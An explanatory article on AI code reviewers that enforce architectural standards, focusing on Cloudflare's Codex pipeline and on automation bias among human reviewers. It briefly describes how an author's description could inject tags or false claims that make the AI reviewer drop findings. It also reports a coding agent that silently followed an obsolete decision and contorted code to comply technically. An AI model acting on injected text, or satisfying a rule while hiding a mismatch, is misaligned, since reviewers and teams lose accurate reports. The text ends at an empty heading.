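# AI code review against architectural standards, and the risk that reviewers defer to it

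## Code review, architectural standards and automation bias

In code review, software developers read one another's changes to a program before those changes join the shared code. Some companies now also use an AI reviewer, a system built on a large language model that reads each proposed change and posts comments or a verdict. A few have it check changes against their own rules for how their software should be structured, and let it block a change when it reports a breach. People usually still review the changes too, but they may look less carefully once the AI has given its verdict.

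### From pull request to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop builds a page that shows customers their past orders. She writes the code in her own copy of the program, then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review her change before it enters the shared code. GitLab, a code-hosting service, calls this a merge request. The pull request contains a description and a diff, which shows the lines she added, removed or altered. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025, describes six usual steps. The developer creates the change, a person or a tool assigns reviewers, the reviewers comment, the developer revises and replies, a reviewer approves, and the developer merges.

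Automated checks run around those steps, and the human reviewer is one safeguard among several. *Warnings* (Li, Liang and Avgeriou, 2022) studied open-source projects in which the review tool Gerrit first confirms that the code has no obvious compilation errors. People then comment and vote, and the change must pass integration tests before it merges. Many teams also run a linter, a program that checks code against fixed rules and gives the same answer every time. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which each change comes with a test plan, and engineers release new code in stages and watch the logs so that they can undo it quickly.

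Finding defects is the obvious purpose of code review, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones, though changes that skip review may well differ in other ways. However, *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites research at Microsoft in which Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews there did not catch deep logic errors and were mainly useful for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain. The paper argues for replacing human inspection with coding agents, so its authors have a reason to stress that result. Still, they also cite Bacchelli and Bird, who found that reviewers' comments are mostly style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent.

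Review has other benefits too. Adams and colleagues point out that authors keep to higher standards when they know peers will examine their code, and that reviewers suggest alternative designs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) adds enforcing coding standards, mentoring junior staff and spreading architectural knowledge across teams. Much of this depends on a person reading the change. If reviewers stop reading because an AI tool has approved the change, they stop learning how the system fits together, which is a loss even when the approval was correct.

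### Architectural standards and how designs erode

An architectural standard is an organisation's rule about how its software is structured, such as which parts may depend on which. For example, the online shop might forbid user-interface code from querying the database directly. Code that draws pages must instead request data from a middle layer of services, and only that layer accesses the database. This is less convenient, but the services check that a customer is entitled to see an order, and engineers can reorganise the database's tables without changing any page, because no page depends on their layout.

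The new order page breaks the rule. To save time, the developer imports the database library and writes one query in the page's own code. The page shows customers the right orders, and every test passes.

Such shortcuts cause problems later, as they accumulate. Li and colleagues define *architecture erosion* as the gap that develops between the architecture a team intended and the one it has implemented. They write that a handful of temporary violations may be harmless, but an accumulation can severely damage both how the system runs and how easily people can change it. If forty of the shop's pages contain their own queries, renaming one database column means finding and fixing forty places. Each page also needs its own copy of the permission check, and somebody will eventually get one wrong.

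Each breach also makes the next one easier to excuse. In one comment that Li and colleagues reproduce, a reviewer did not want to block a change because the requirement was "already violated by existing code". Other reviewers objected to breaches. One, on the cloud platform OpenStack, opposed a patch as "a layer isolation violation" because it made a call directly from the wrong place, and wanted the fix in a different layer. This is close to the shop's rule, but many organisations build OpenStack together.

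Review comments about architectural violations are rare. Li and colleagues collected about 567,000 review comments written between 2014 and 2020 on four projects. They narrowed these to 21,583 with a keyword search, then read those by hand and found 606 that discussed an architectural violation, or roughly one in 940 of the original comments. The search will have missed comments that used other words, so the true number is higher. When reviewers did raise a violation, developers refactored or removed code in 90% of their responses. Noticing a violation therefore seems likely to be harder than getting someone to fix it, although nobody counted the violations that went unnoticed.

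Reviewers sometimes miss breaches because they don't know the rules. Reimann writes in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that guidance at Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, used to be spread across formal documentation, repository files, chat threads and engineers' memories. People who found an answer could not always tell whether it was current or applied to their case. "No engineer could read every standard," Reimann writes, and projects diverged. Cloudflare has since gathered its standards into more than 60 documents that software can read. The rules are now easier to find, but there are still far more than a person can keep in mind while reading a diff.

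The other difficulty is that the diff alone often doesn't show whether a change breaks an architectural rule. In the order page, the breach appears as an import and a query, both ordinary lines of code. To see that they are forbidden, a reviewer has to know which layer the file belongs to and remember a rule written elsewhere. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, note that reviewers rely on a change's rationale, its dependencies and the surrounding code as well as the changed lines. Developers often leave out the rationale. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description. Reviewers' attention is also limited. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on earlier studies in which the size of a change and its spread across files affected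 both the load on reviewers and the defects they found.

Occasionally, a pattern that reviewers let through causes widespread damage. Cloudflare traced its global outages of November 18 and December 5, 2025 to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. One of its rules now requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state before processing anything. Cloudflare says earlier enforcement would have prevented both outages by rejecting the changes at the merge request stage. The company made that judgement in hindsight, knowing which pattern to look for, and assumed that the checker would have caught both cases. Still, it explains the appeal of an AI reviewer, which can compare every change with the rules at a scale no human could match.

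### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

An AI reviewer will sometimes be wrong, and companies that keep a person in the loop rely on that person to notice. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began examining this arrangement in cockpits and control rooms decades ago. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse* of automation, or over-reliance, from *disuse*, the neglect of automation that would have helped. They used *abuse* for cases where managers and designers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people working alongside it.

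Automation bias is a form of misuse in which people give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the machine's answer instead of looking for themselves.

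Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report for NASA. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a *commission error* when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

Both kinds of error can happen with the shop's database rule. Suppose the AI reviewer posts nothing about the query in the order page, and a human reviewer who would have spotted it unaided approves the change. The human has made an omission error. A commission error can happen when the AI reviewer reports a breach in a file that belongs to the service layer, where queries are allowed, but sits in a folder with a misleading name. The human reviewer could discover the mistake by reading the file for a minute,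 but instead tells the author to rewrite working code. The two errors overlap when the AI reviewer explicitly approves a change that contains a breach, because a person who relies on that approval to merge the change has both followed wrong advice and overlooked the breach.

An experiment in Skitka's report measured both errors. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position at points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six and a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions,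 although the correct reading was on the same screen.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, but they still deferred to it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, offers a possible explanation. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and factors such as workload, effort and self-confidence can keep people's reliance from matching their trust. A survey in which code reviewers report modest trust in their AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence that they check its findings. The experiment is a limited guide to code review because its participants were students with little at stake who could check the aid at a glance, whereas checking an architectural finding may mean opening several files.

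Students also did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, but lost about two on the events it failed to flag and about four on those where it gave wrong instructions. Whether the overall gain justifies relying on the aid depends on which events matter most. In code review, one missed breach that exposes customers' orders could outweigh many correct remarks about naming.

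Medicine provides a similar case with higher stakes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. The value of following the alerts therefore depended on how often they were correct.

Lee and See call a person's trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that level and leads to misuse, while distrust falls below it and leads to disuse. So a reviewer who accepts an automated finding without checking it is not necessarily biased. If a linter has flagged forbidden database imports for years without a mistake, repeating its work by hand wastes the reviewer's attention. Lee and See also say that trust should be specific to a function. A reviewer might reasonably accept an AI reviewer's finding about a direct database import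 after a quick look, but still work out for herself whether the shop needs the new service.

Parasuraman and Riley blame disuse, in which people distrust and neglect automation, mostly on false alarms. These often arise because designers ignore how rare the problem is. If ten of 1,000 pull requests break the database rule, and an AI reviewer catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 50 of its 59 findings are false. Reviewers who learn to dismiss the false findings will dismiss most of the nine real ones too. Rahman and colleagues see both dangers in the review of AI-written code, where reviewers may accept plausible changes they have examined poorly if they over-rely on AI, or reject useful ones if they under-rely on it.

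### Why the matter became pressing in 2025 and 2026

The number of changes that need review has grown quickly, mainly because AI now writes so much of the code. In a May 2026 paper, Adams and colleagues report that at Meta the number of significant lines in each change merged by a human rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the company attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. Each developer's monthly output of lines would have roughly tripled if both figures covered the same changes, but the first covers only changes merged by humans and the second may include others. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, by an amount the paper does not give, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Adams and colleagues withhold the exact dates of the period for confidentiality.

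Meta is an unusual company, but others also report growth. Houck reports in the newsletter of DX, a developer-productivity firm, that the median pull request grew by 64%, based on the firm's own analysis. Cloudflare's merge requests rose from about 5,600 a week to more than 8,700 as its engineers adopted AI tools, peaking at 10,952 in one week of March 2026.

Heavier workloads probably make over-reliance more likely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A developer with her own work to finish and a long queue of pull requests is in a similar position.

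The work left to human reviewers has also changed. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 71% said that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting code. Some interviewees said that AI makes it easy to build a design and try it out, so the first conversation about it may take place in the pull request. Developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty in keeping up with the volume.

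## Turning written design rules into checks a machine can apply

The online shop's ban on database queries in page code is easy to check automatically, because a program only has to look for files in one folder that import a library reserved for files in another. Many architectural standards can be broken without leaving such a visible sign. A company that wants machines to apply its standards has to work out which ones a simple program can test, and write the rest in a form that an AI reviewer can use.

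### What fixed checks can express

A linter parses each file into a tree of its parts, such as imports, functions and calls, and searches the tree for forbidden patterns. To apply the shop's rule, it would scan the pages folder in a fraction of a second and report an error for any file that imports the database library.

Dependency tests check how the parts of a program depend on one another. ArchUnit, a Java library, works out from the compiled code which classes (units of a Java program) refer to which others. An engineer can then write "no class in the pages package may depend on a class in the database package" as an ordinary test, which runs with all the others. If code already breaks the rule, ArchUnit can record those violations so that the test fails only on new ones.

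Such tests can enforce rules that written instructions fail to enforce. gzkit's *Architectural Enforcement Protocol*, a proposal from February 2026, describes AI coding agents whose written briefs required them to reuse the project's existing adapters, the modules that connect a program to other systems. The agents wrote standalone versions anyway, and every test passed. The proposed remedy includes a test that parses the code and checks each adapter against a numbered design decision.

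Fixed checks work less well when a rule depends on what the code is for. Valmis (2026) gives a composite example in the O'Reilly article *Architectural Guardrails for AI-Generated Code*. An AI agent writes code that saves customer records straight to the database, bypassing the company's internal software service for customer data. The code is clean, and a reviewer new to the team approves it. Two weeks later, someone notices that the records lack audit-log entries, which only that service creates. The team had banned direct access for this reason two years earlier, in a document nobody remembered.

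Valmis writes that a linter can't enforce such a ban because the ban concerns meaning rather than syntax. That seems too strong. If only the customer service needs the database library, a dependency test would catch the breach, and the team's mistake was not writing one. The test would miss the breach if the new code also needed the database for legitimate purposes, since the import looks the same whether or not the code touches customer records.

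Rules that call for judgement are even harder to turn into checks. Conduction's *Writing ADRs for AI Agents*, a guide from a Dutch software company, leaves the 150-character limit on lines to a linter and keeps its written rules for matters of judgement. One rule requires controllers, the code that receives web requests, to be "thin", meaning they may direct requests, validate them and return responses, but may not contain business logic. A program can count a controller's lines, but a limit on length could flag a long controller that only validates a complicated form and miss a short one that decides who gets a refund.

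One team's review history gives a rough idea of how many rules need judgement. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) had AI agents collect 4,176 comments and summaries by twelve reviewers on a team with an open-source repository, then turn the recurring points into 57 checks. Of these, 26 could run as lint rules or scripts, 11 belonged in a style guide, 8 were requirements for tests, and the remaining 12, about a fifth, needed judgement. This split is a model's proposal for a single team and does not weight the checks by importance.

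### Architecture decision records

Many teams keep their design rules in architecture decision records (ADRs). *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's website, defines an ADR as a short document that explains a single decision, its context and its significant consequences. The context matters because circumstances change. In *ADR-001*, Danks (2025) repeats Michael Nygard's 2011 warning that engineers who don't know the reason for an old decision tend to accept or reverse it blindly.

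The simplest way to have a machine apply ADRs is to give them to an AI reviewer as instructions. *ADR in Code* (2026) presents a small demonstration in which the AI reviewer receives a bookshop program's three documented decisions on every pull request. Three short documents fit easily into a model's instructions, but an organisation with dozens of long ones has to decide which parts to include and who may add to them.

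### How Cloudflare's Codex works

Cloudflare calls its collection of standards the Codex. As Reimann describes it, the company divides the Codex into domains such as security, reliability and TypeScript, and gives each domain an owner responsible for its content and consistency. Any interested and competent employee can propose a standard by opening a merge request, so rules go through review much as code does. A growing group of reviewers comments over several rounds before the domain owner gives final approval.

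Every proposal follows a set format called a Request for Comments (RFC), named after the documents that define internet standards. A header gives the RFC's domain and status. The requirements use two keywords from RFC 2119, a 1997 internet standard. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD allows departures for a good reason once people have weighed the consequences. Authors therefore have to decide how strict each rule is when they write it, so the AI reviewer doesn't have to guess from their tone.

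Giving Cloudflare's AI reviewer every RFC in full would strain its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and make its results worse, so another AI agent extracts the MUST and SHOULD statements into JSON, a text format with labelled fields. Each statement has its keyword, its wording, a link to the full RFC and a short identifier called a slug. The slug stays the same when the RFC changes, so Cloudflare can track a rule across systems and handle exceptions to it. The company first tried condensed prose documents, but moved to JSON so that agents could filter the rules more accurately.

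A rule extracted from an RFC can lose the context that limits it. If the preceding paragraph restricts the rule to public services, for example, the extracted sentence could seem to apply everywhere. The published sample also has no field for the reason behind a rule. The AI reviewer can open the full RFC for more context, but it may not detect when this is necessary. Reimann does not mention people checking the extracted statements.

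A new RFC starts as "approved", and the AI reviewer may report breaches immediately, but only as recommendations. Once Cloudflare promotes the RFC to "enforced", the AI reviewer responds to a breach of a MUST by withholding approval or blocking the merge, depending on severity. Reimann says this separate step gives teams time to absorb new requirements and allows for rules whose enforcement needs more work. It could also let a domain owner spot wrong findings before those findings delay anyone's work.

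Cloudflare checks some of its rules with linters instead of a language model. An AI review usually takes a couple of minutes, and engineers complained about the wait and the extra round of fixes. For rules that are specific to one programming language and can be checked mechanically, the company now supplies linter settings that show problems in milliseconds. It started with TypeScript, is developing a Rust linter and plans to cover Go next. Reimann gives speed as the reason, but linters are also more predictable. Language models are non-deterministic, as *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) points out, so the same change may get different findings on different runs.

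### One rule from proposal to enforcement

One Codex rule is "API request and response schemas MUST be documented using an OpenAPI spec". An API is the set of requests that one program can make to another, and a schema lists the fields in each request or response. OpenAPI is a standard file format for describing both, and tools can use the file to generate documentation, tests and the code that other programs use to make requests.

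The rule comes from RFC 14, which covers services in the control plane, the part of Cloudflare's systems that manages configuration. Under the Codex process, someone proposed the RFC, colleagues commented on it, and the owner of the control-plane domain approved it. Because the rule uses MUST, a team can't decide its API is too small to document.

The extraction agent then turned the sentence into a JSON statement with the level MUST and the slug `api-schemas-must-be-documented-in-openapi-spec`. Another statement from the same RFC, on how to send configuration to Cloudflare's edge network, has the level SHOULD. Breaking this second rule can never block a merge, even though both rules have the same status.

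Suppose an engineer renames a field in an API response from `zone` to `region` and forgets to update the OpenAPI file. The code works and its own tests pass, but any program generated from the old file will look for a field that no longer exists. The AI reviewer compares the diff with the statement and posts a finding because the response has changed and the OpenAPI file has not. RFC 14 is "approved" in Reimann's sample, so the finding is only advice and the engineer can merge despite the word MUST. If Cloudflare promoted the RFC, the same finding could stop the merge.

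A script could do part of this work by comparing the fields in the code with those in the OpenAPI file and failing if they differ. It would probably catch the renamed field more reliably than a language model, but it would need every service to declare its fields in a consistent way, whatever language the service uses. The script also couldn't judge whether a description is useful to readers, and the rule doesn't specify whether "documented" requires that or whether temporary debugging APIs count. If a team keeps its OpenAPI file in a separate repository, the diff will never show an update to that file, and the AI reviewer may raise a false alarm.

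Valmis would let language models find relevant rules and make recommendations, but not decide whether to block a change. Every block, Valmis argues, should follow from explicit rules and evidence that another person can reproduce. This would help a developer who wants to know why her change failed. It would also reduce rules such as "controllers must be thin" to advice, because nobody can yet write a fixed test for them. Valmis has a commercial interest in this position as the founder of Mneme HQ, which makes a tool for enforcing architectural decisions, according to Valmis's author profile. The article also objects that an AI reviewer has no lasting access to a team's decisions, but Cloudflare's reviewer retrieves them for every review.

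### Vague, outdated and conflicting rules

A rule that uses the word MUST is mandatory, but its meaning can still be unclear. "Controllers MUST be thin" is as strict as the OpenAPI rule but much harder to apply consistently. A team can sometimes replace such a rule with a narrower one, such as a ban on controllers importing the refund module. A linter can check that, although it will miss refund logic written directly in the controller.

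Sometimes a rule is unclear because the team never agreed on it. In Cate's analysis, the architectural rule that came up most often was dependency injection, in which a component receives the other components it needs instead of creating them, yet only half of the reviewers ever raised it. The AI agents also recommended against mechanically enforcing 16 norms that code authors had disputed at least once. An automated gate that enforced them could have turned some reviewers' preferences into company policy.

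Cate also checked whether missed problems had caused harm. Later fixes touched the same lines in 20 of the 345 cases that the agents could trace, compared with about 17 expected based on other new code in the same pull requests. This is weak evidence about architecture, because the follow-up lasted at most 42 days and architectural damage usually takes longer to appear. Still, the result is a reason to ask what harm a rule prevents before letting it block anything.

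Good decisions also go out of date. In *Good Architecture Is a Function of Time* (2026), Cate recalls working on the mobile app for Google Slides, which lacked a proper API because an earlier decision had put everything in the JavaScript layer. That decision was probably reasonable at the time, but the team did not anticipate people doing real work on phones and tablets, or AI tools that need to edit slides. InfoQ's *Architectural Change Cases* recommends considering in advance how a decision might have to change, which exposes the assumptions behind it.

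A review date can also help. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Architectural Decision Records* page was due for review by December 19, 2025, and after that date it carried a notice that its content might be outdated. An AI reviewer that receives only the text of one record won't see such a notice, so it can detect an overdue review only if the record itself includes the date.

Replaced decisions cause a similar problem. The Fowler entry advises against editing an ADR when the decision changes, and recommends linking it to a new one. This preserves the history but leaves obsolete rules in the folder. *your adrs are costing you tokens* warns that a model which reads an obsolete record before checking its status will confidently write code for the old architecture. In *Coding Agents Love Decision Records*, Davidson (2026) describes often editing the record itself and relying on Git, the version-control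 system, to keep the earlier text. For automated checks, editing the record seems safer than leaving the model to sort old rules from new. A team that prefers to keep the old records could filter them out by status before giving the rest to the model.

Two current decisions can also conflict. Valmis wrote a second O'Reilly article on the subject, *When Architecture Decisions Actually Apply* (2026). *Why AI Architectural Governance Needs Precedence Semantics*, a post for Mneme HQ, sets out a procedure for resolving such conflicts. In its example, ADR-014 requires all access to stored data to go through a shared layer of code. Eight months later, ADR-022 lets the payments service call the software of Stripe, a payment processor, directly, because the shared layer doesn't suit the way Stripe prevents duplicate charges. One AI tool follows the first decision and another follows the second, so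 the program ends up with both patterns. Valmis proposes comparing five properties in a fixed order and stopping at the first that separates the two decisions.

| Property | Which decision wins | Result for the payments service |
|---|---|---|
| Status | One in force beats one that the team has withdrawn | Both are in force |
| Replacement | One that explicitly replaces the other | Neither replaces the other |
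| Scope | The one that covers fewer files | ADR-022 wins |
| Priority | The more important one, such as a security rule | Not needed |
| Date | The newer one | Not needed |

The procedure gives every tool the same answer, but that answer can be wrong. Because it ranks rules by scope before priority, a minor exception for the payments folder would override a critical security rule that covers all services. A company using this order would want its security team to approve every narrower rule before it takes effect.

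Scope is also hard to express as a list of files. DECIDER, an open-source tool in the Ecosyste.ms directory, attaches file-path patterns to each decision and returns the decisions that apply to a diff. But ADR-022 covers only calls to Stripe. If a tool let ADR-022 replace ADR-014 throughout the payments folder, payments code could query the company's own database directly, which neither decision was meant to allow. Somebody still has to work out how far the two decisions overlap.

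Exceptions need a written reason as well as a scope. Infusionsoft, a business software company, requires an internal comment wherever an API departs from its "should" guidance. The comment must explain the departure and link to the policy on exceptions. Infusionsoft gives the example of a field that stores times in an unusual format to match an older system. The comment is meant to stop other engineers from copying the format or citing it as precedent. An AI reviewer could also use the comment to avoid reporting the same justified exception on every later change.

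### How a wrong rule spreads

Davidson describes an AI coding agent that kept applying an obsolete decision. An ADR still required a way of storing data that the project had outgrown. The agent used the old method in a new feature without pointing out the mismatch. It added another layer of code to make the new requirement technically comply, and the result made the program worse.

An AI reviewer that can block merges could spread poor designs across a company by enforcing a rule where it doesn't fit. Suppose an online shop requires all code to fetch orders through the order service, one at a time. This works for a page that shows a customer five past orders. Then a developer has to write a monthly report on 200,000 orders. A single database query would do it, but the AI reviewer blocks the query and accepts a version that makes 200,000 separate requests. The report is slow, so she adds a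 stored copy of the data and a program to refresh it. The next developer who needs a report copies both because they have already passed review.

Inconsistent human review limits the damage from a bad rule. In Cate's analysis, the median reviewer raised only about 20% of the problems in the pull requests they reviewed. Reviewers this inconsistent let many real breaches through, but they also let developers ignore a bad rule, and some would question a report that makes 200,000 requests. An AI reviewer that applies the rule every time removes that leeway. The shop's records would then show perfect compliance, and abandoning the rule would mean rewriting every report built around it.

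Using the same rules at several stages adds to the risk. Cloudflare checks both design documents and code against the Codex, so a mistaken rule could shape the design, and the AI reviewer would then judge the resulting code to be correct. Agreement between the two checks would be weak evidence that the rule was good.

Davidson's remedy is to tell agents to treat accepted decisions as binding, but to stop and propose a change when a task conflicts with one. However, agents that could update the records filled them with amendments and justifications until people found them hard to read, so Davidson now tells agents to keep each record short and state each rule only once. At Cloudflare, employees can propose standards through a merge request, and the slugs let the company track individual rules over time. If people keep overriding findings under one slug, the domain owner has good reason to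 reread that rule.

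## How an AI reviewer goes from a code change to a verdict

The first AI reviewer Cloudflare built was a single prompt that gave a language model the diff and asked it to find bugs. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the model reported syntax errors that did not exist and suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it. The company replaced the prompt with a pipeline in which ordinary code decides which files the models read and how many models run. Up to seven specialist reviewers then look for different kinds of problem, and another model, the coordinator, merges their findings and chooses a verdict. The pipeline can miss or discard a real problem at any stage, and the human reviewer normally sees only what the coordinator posts.

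Suppose an engineer adds an endpoint (an address where other programs can send requests) to one of Cloudflare's control-plane services. The endpoint returns a list of a customer's recent configuration changes. Her merge request contains 140 lines across five source files, plus an updated lock file, which records the exact versions of the service's third-party libraries. She forgets to describe the endpoint in the service's OpenAPI file, which breaks the Codex rule that API schemas MUST be documented there.

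### Choosing the files and the number of models

Before any model runs, a filter removes files that are rarely worth reading, such as lock files, copies of outside libraries and compressed code for browsers. It also removes files whose first few lines show signs that a program generated them. The filter keeps database migrations, the scripts that change a database's structure, because they need review even though tools often mark them as generated.

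One of the signs is `/* eslint-disable */`, a comment that switches off a JavaScript linter. Developers also type this comment by hand to avoid linter warnings, so a handwritten file could go unchecked by both the linter and the AI reviewer. Cloudflare doesn't mention listing the skipped files in the review comment, and a human reviewer could easily assume the AI had read the whole diff. In the endpoint change, the filter removes only the lock file.

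A short program then assigns a risk tier. A change gets a full review if it touches more than 50 files or any file whose path suggests that it is security-related, such as one in an `auth/` or `crypto/` folder. Otherwise, the tier depends on the size of the change. The costs below are averages for March 10 to April 9, 2026.

| Tier | Lines changed | Files | What runs | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
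| Trivial | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Coordinator and one general reviewer | $0.20 |
| Lite | 11 to 100 | Up to 20 | Coordinator and three others, including code quality and documentation | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger | Any number | Coordinator and up to seven specialists | $1.68 |

The endpoint change has 140 lines, so it gets a full review. But the number of lines is a poor guide to architectural risk. The forbidden import and query in the online shop's order page might take only three lines. If the Cloudflare engineer's endpoint reused an existing function, her change might take only eight lines and fall into the trivial tier. Reimann writes that the AI reviewer retrieves the Codex for each review, but the trivial tier has no specialist dedicated to applying it. Almost a fifth of Cloudflare's review runs in that first month were in the trivial tier.

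### What the specialists read and what they ignore

Each of the seven specialists is a separate model session with its own instructions. They cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the Codex, and AGENTS.md, a file that AI coding agents read to learn how a project works. The AGENTS.md specialist flags when someone makes a major change, such as replacing the build tool, without updating the file.

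The specialists share a file containing the merge request's description and comments, and each reads the parts of the diff relevant to its subject. They can also open other source files and search the repository. The Codex specialist can therefore check whether the new endpoint appears in the OpenAPI file, if that file is in the same repository.

Teams can also supply their own instructions, sometimes through a shared template. If the system fails to fetch a template, the review continues without it. This keeps a minor fault from delaying everyone's work, but the resulting comment may look just like one informed by the team's conventions.

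The merge request's description is a weak point because its author controls it. An author could insert formatting tags that make the coordinator treat part of the description as official information about the change, so Cloudflare strips those tags out. This doesn't remove false claims written in ordinary prose. If the engineer falsely wrote that another team had already documented the endpoint, a model might drop a correct finding.

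In April 2026, Cloudflare used its most capable models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, only for the coordinator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model unrelated to Cloudflare's standards of the same name, reviewed code quality, security and performance. The cheaper Kimi K2.5 handled documentation, releases and AGENTS.md. These assignments may have changed since. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (October 2026) reports that the cost of each run had doubled, and that the company then reduced its bill by caching prompts and changing how it routes work to models.

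Each specialist's instructions tell it what to report and what to ignore. The security specialist must report only problems that are "exploitable or concretely dangerous", such as hardcoded passwords or missing checks on untrusted data. It must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions and problems in old code that the change doesn't affect. It also must not suggest using a different library or propose extra layers of defence where the main defence is adequate. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompt, because without them the models produce a flood of speculative warnings that developers quickly learn to ignore.

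Specialists label a finding critical if it will cause an outage or can be exploited, a warning if it is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and a suggestion if it is an improvement worth considering. These definitions suit bugs better than architectural damage. A specialist that applied them literally could reasonably label the shop's first direct database query a suggestion, and might give the fortieth the same label.

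Specialists can also fail to finish. Each has five minutes, except the code quality specialist, which has ten, and the whole group has 25. The system stops any session that produces no output for 60 seconds. If a model is overloaded, the system can switch to an older one from the same family, such as Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.7, so different models may judge two similar changes, even on the same morning. If the Codex specialist ran out of time on the endpoint change, the other six could still return their findings. Cloudflare doesn't say whether the posted comment would show that the Codex review was missing.

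### The coordinator and the verdict

Suppose the Codex and documentation specialists both report the missing OpenAPI entry in the endpoint change, and the performance specialist warns that the endpoint could return thousands of records at once. The coordinator merges the two documentation findings and puts the result in the best-fitting section. Because the performance warning is uncertain, the coordinator checks the source code, finds that another function already limits the list to 50 records, and drops the warning.

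This filtering spares the engineer a false alarm, but it can also remove a correct finding. The coordinator is told to discard speculative issues, minor quibbles, false positives and findings that contradict the project's conventions. If a dozen older endpoints in the service are undocumented too, the coordinator might conclude that this is the convention, as human reviewers sometimes do.

If the coordinator drops the finding about the OpenAPI file, the human reviewer sees a comment that doesn't mention documentation. The comment would look the same if the Codex specialist had checked the endpoint and found it properly documented, so she can't tell from it which happened. If she takes the silence as evidence of compliance and therefore doesn't open the OpenAPI file, she makes an omission error.

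After filtering, the coordinator chooses a verdict from a fixed rubric.

| What remains after filtering | Verdict | What the AI reviewer does in GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | `approved` | Approves the change |
| Only suggestions | `approved_with_comments` | Approves the change |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | `approved_with_comments` | Approves the change |
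| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | `minor_issues` | Withdraws any approval it gave earlier |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production safety | `significant_concerns` | Requests changes and blocks the merge |

The rubric deliberately favours approval, so one warning in an otherwise clean change still leads to `approved_with_comments`. This limits the delay from false alarms, but it also means that the AI reviewer approves some changes in which it has found a concrete risk. GitLab receives the same approval command for the top three rows, so a human who looks only at the approval status can't tell a clean change from one with warnings. The model also has to judge when "some warnings" become a pattern of risk, and it may decide differently on another run.

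Apache Doris, an open-source database project, gives its AI review less authority. Its *review and ci* says that a pass comment records the AI review of one commit (one saved version of the code) and does not replace a reviewer's approval. The project's tool posts no pass if it has a serious finding, the review did not settle on a result, the model was unsuitable, or the code changed during the review. A pass therefore has a fairly precise meaning, but a missing pass could have any of those causes, or nobody may have run the tool.

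### The same finding under an approved and an enforced rule

The verdict on the undocumented endpoint depends on the status of the rule. Suppose the coordinator keeps the finding and rates it a warning. If RFC 14, which contains the rule, is only "approved", the AI reviewer approves the change with the verdict `approved_with_comments`. A colleague who opens the comment can read about the missing entry and probably look up the rule, since sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare* (2026), a third-party summary of a company post, says that findings cite specific Codex rules. But the process doesn't require the engineer to act on the finding before she merges.

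If RFC 14 is "enforced", the AI reviewer would probably just withhold approval, because a missing description is unlikely to cause an outage. Whether this also prevents the merge presumably depends on which approvals the project requires. Under the general rubric, the reviewer would approve a change with a single warning, so enforcement has to override that rubric. Cloudflare doesn't explain how the coordinator combines the two.

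Promoting a rule to "enforced" changes only what happens after a finding. If the Codex specialist overlooks the missing entry, or the coordinator drops the finding, the engineer gets an ordinary approval whether the rule is enforced or optional. That approval may mislead a human reviewer more if she knows the rule is enforced, because she has more reason to assume that the AI reviewer would have stopped a breach.

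Neither outcome shows whether the endpoint should exist. Another service may already provide the same list, or the team may be trying to move such requests elsewhere. Cloudflare says its AI reviewer cannot yet replace human review, and lists architectural awareness first among its limitations. The models have access to the diff and the surrounding code, but lack the full context of why engineers designed a system in a certain way and whether a change moves the architecture in the right direction. They can also report that an API has changed, but cannot confirm that every program using it has been updated to match.

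### Replies, re-reviews and "break glass"

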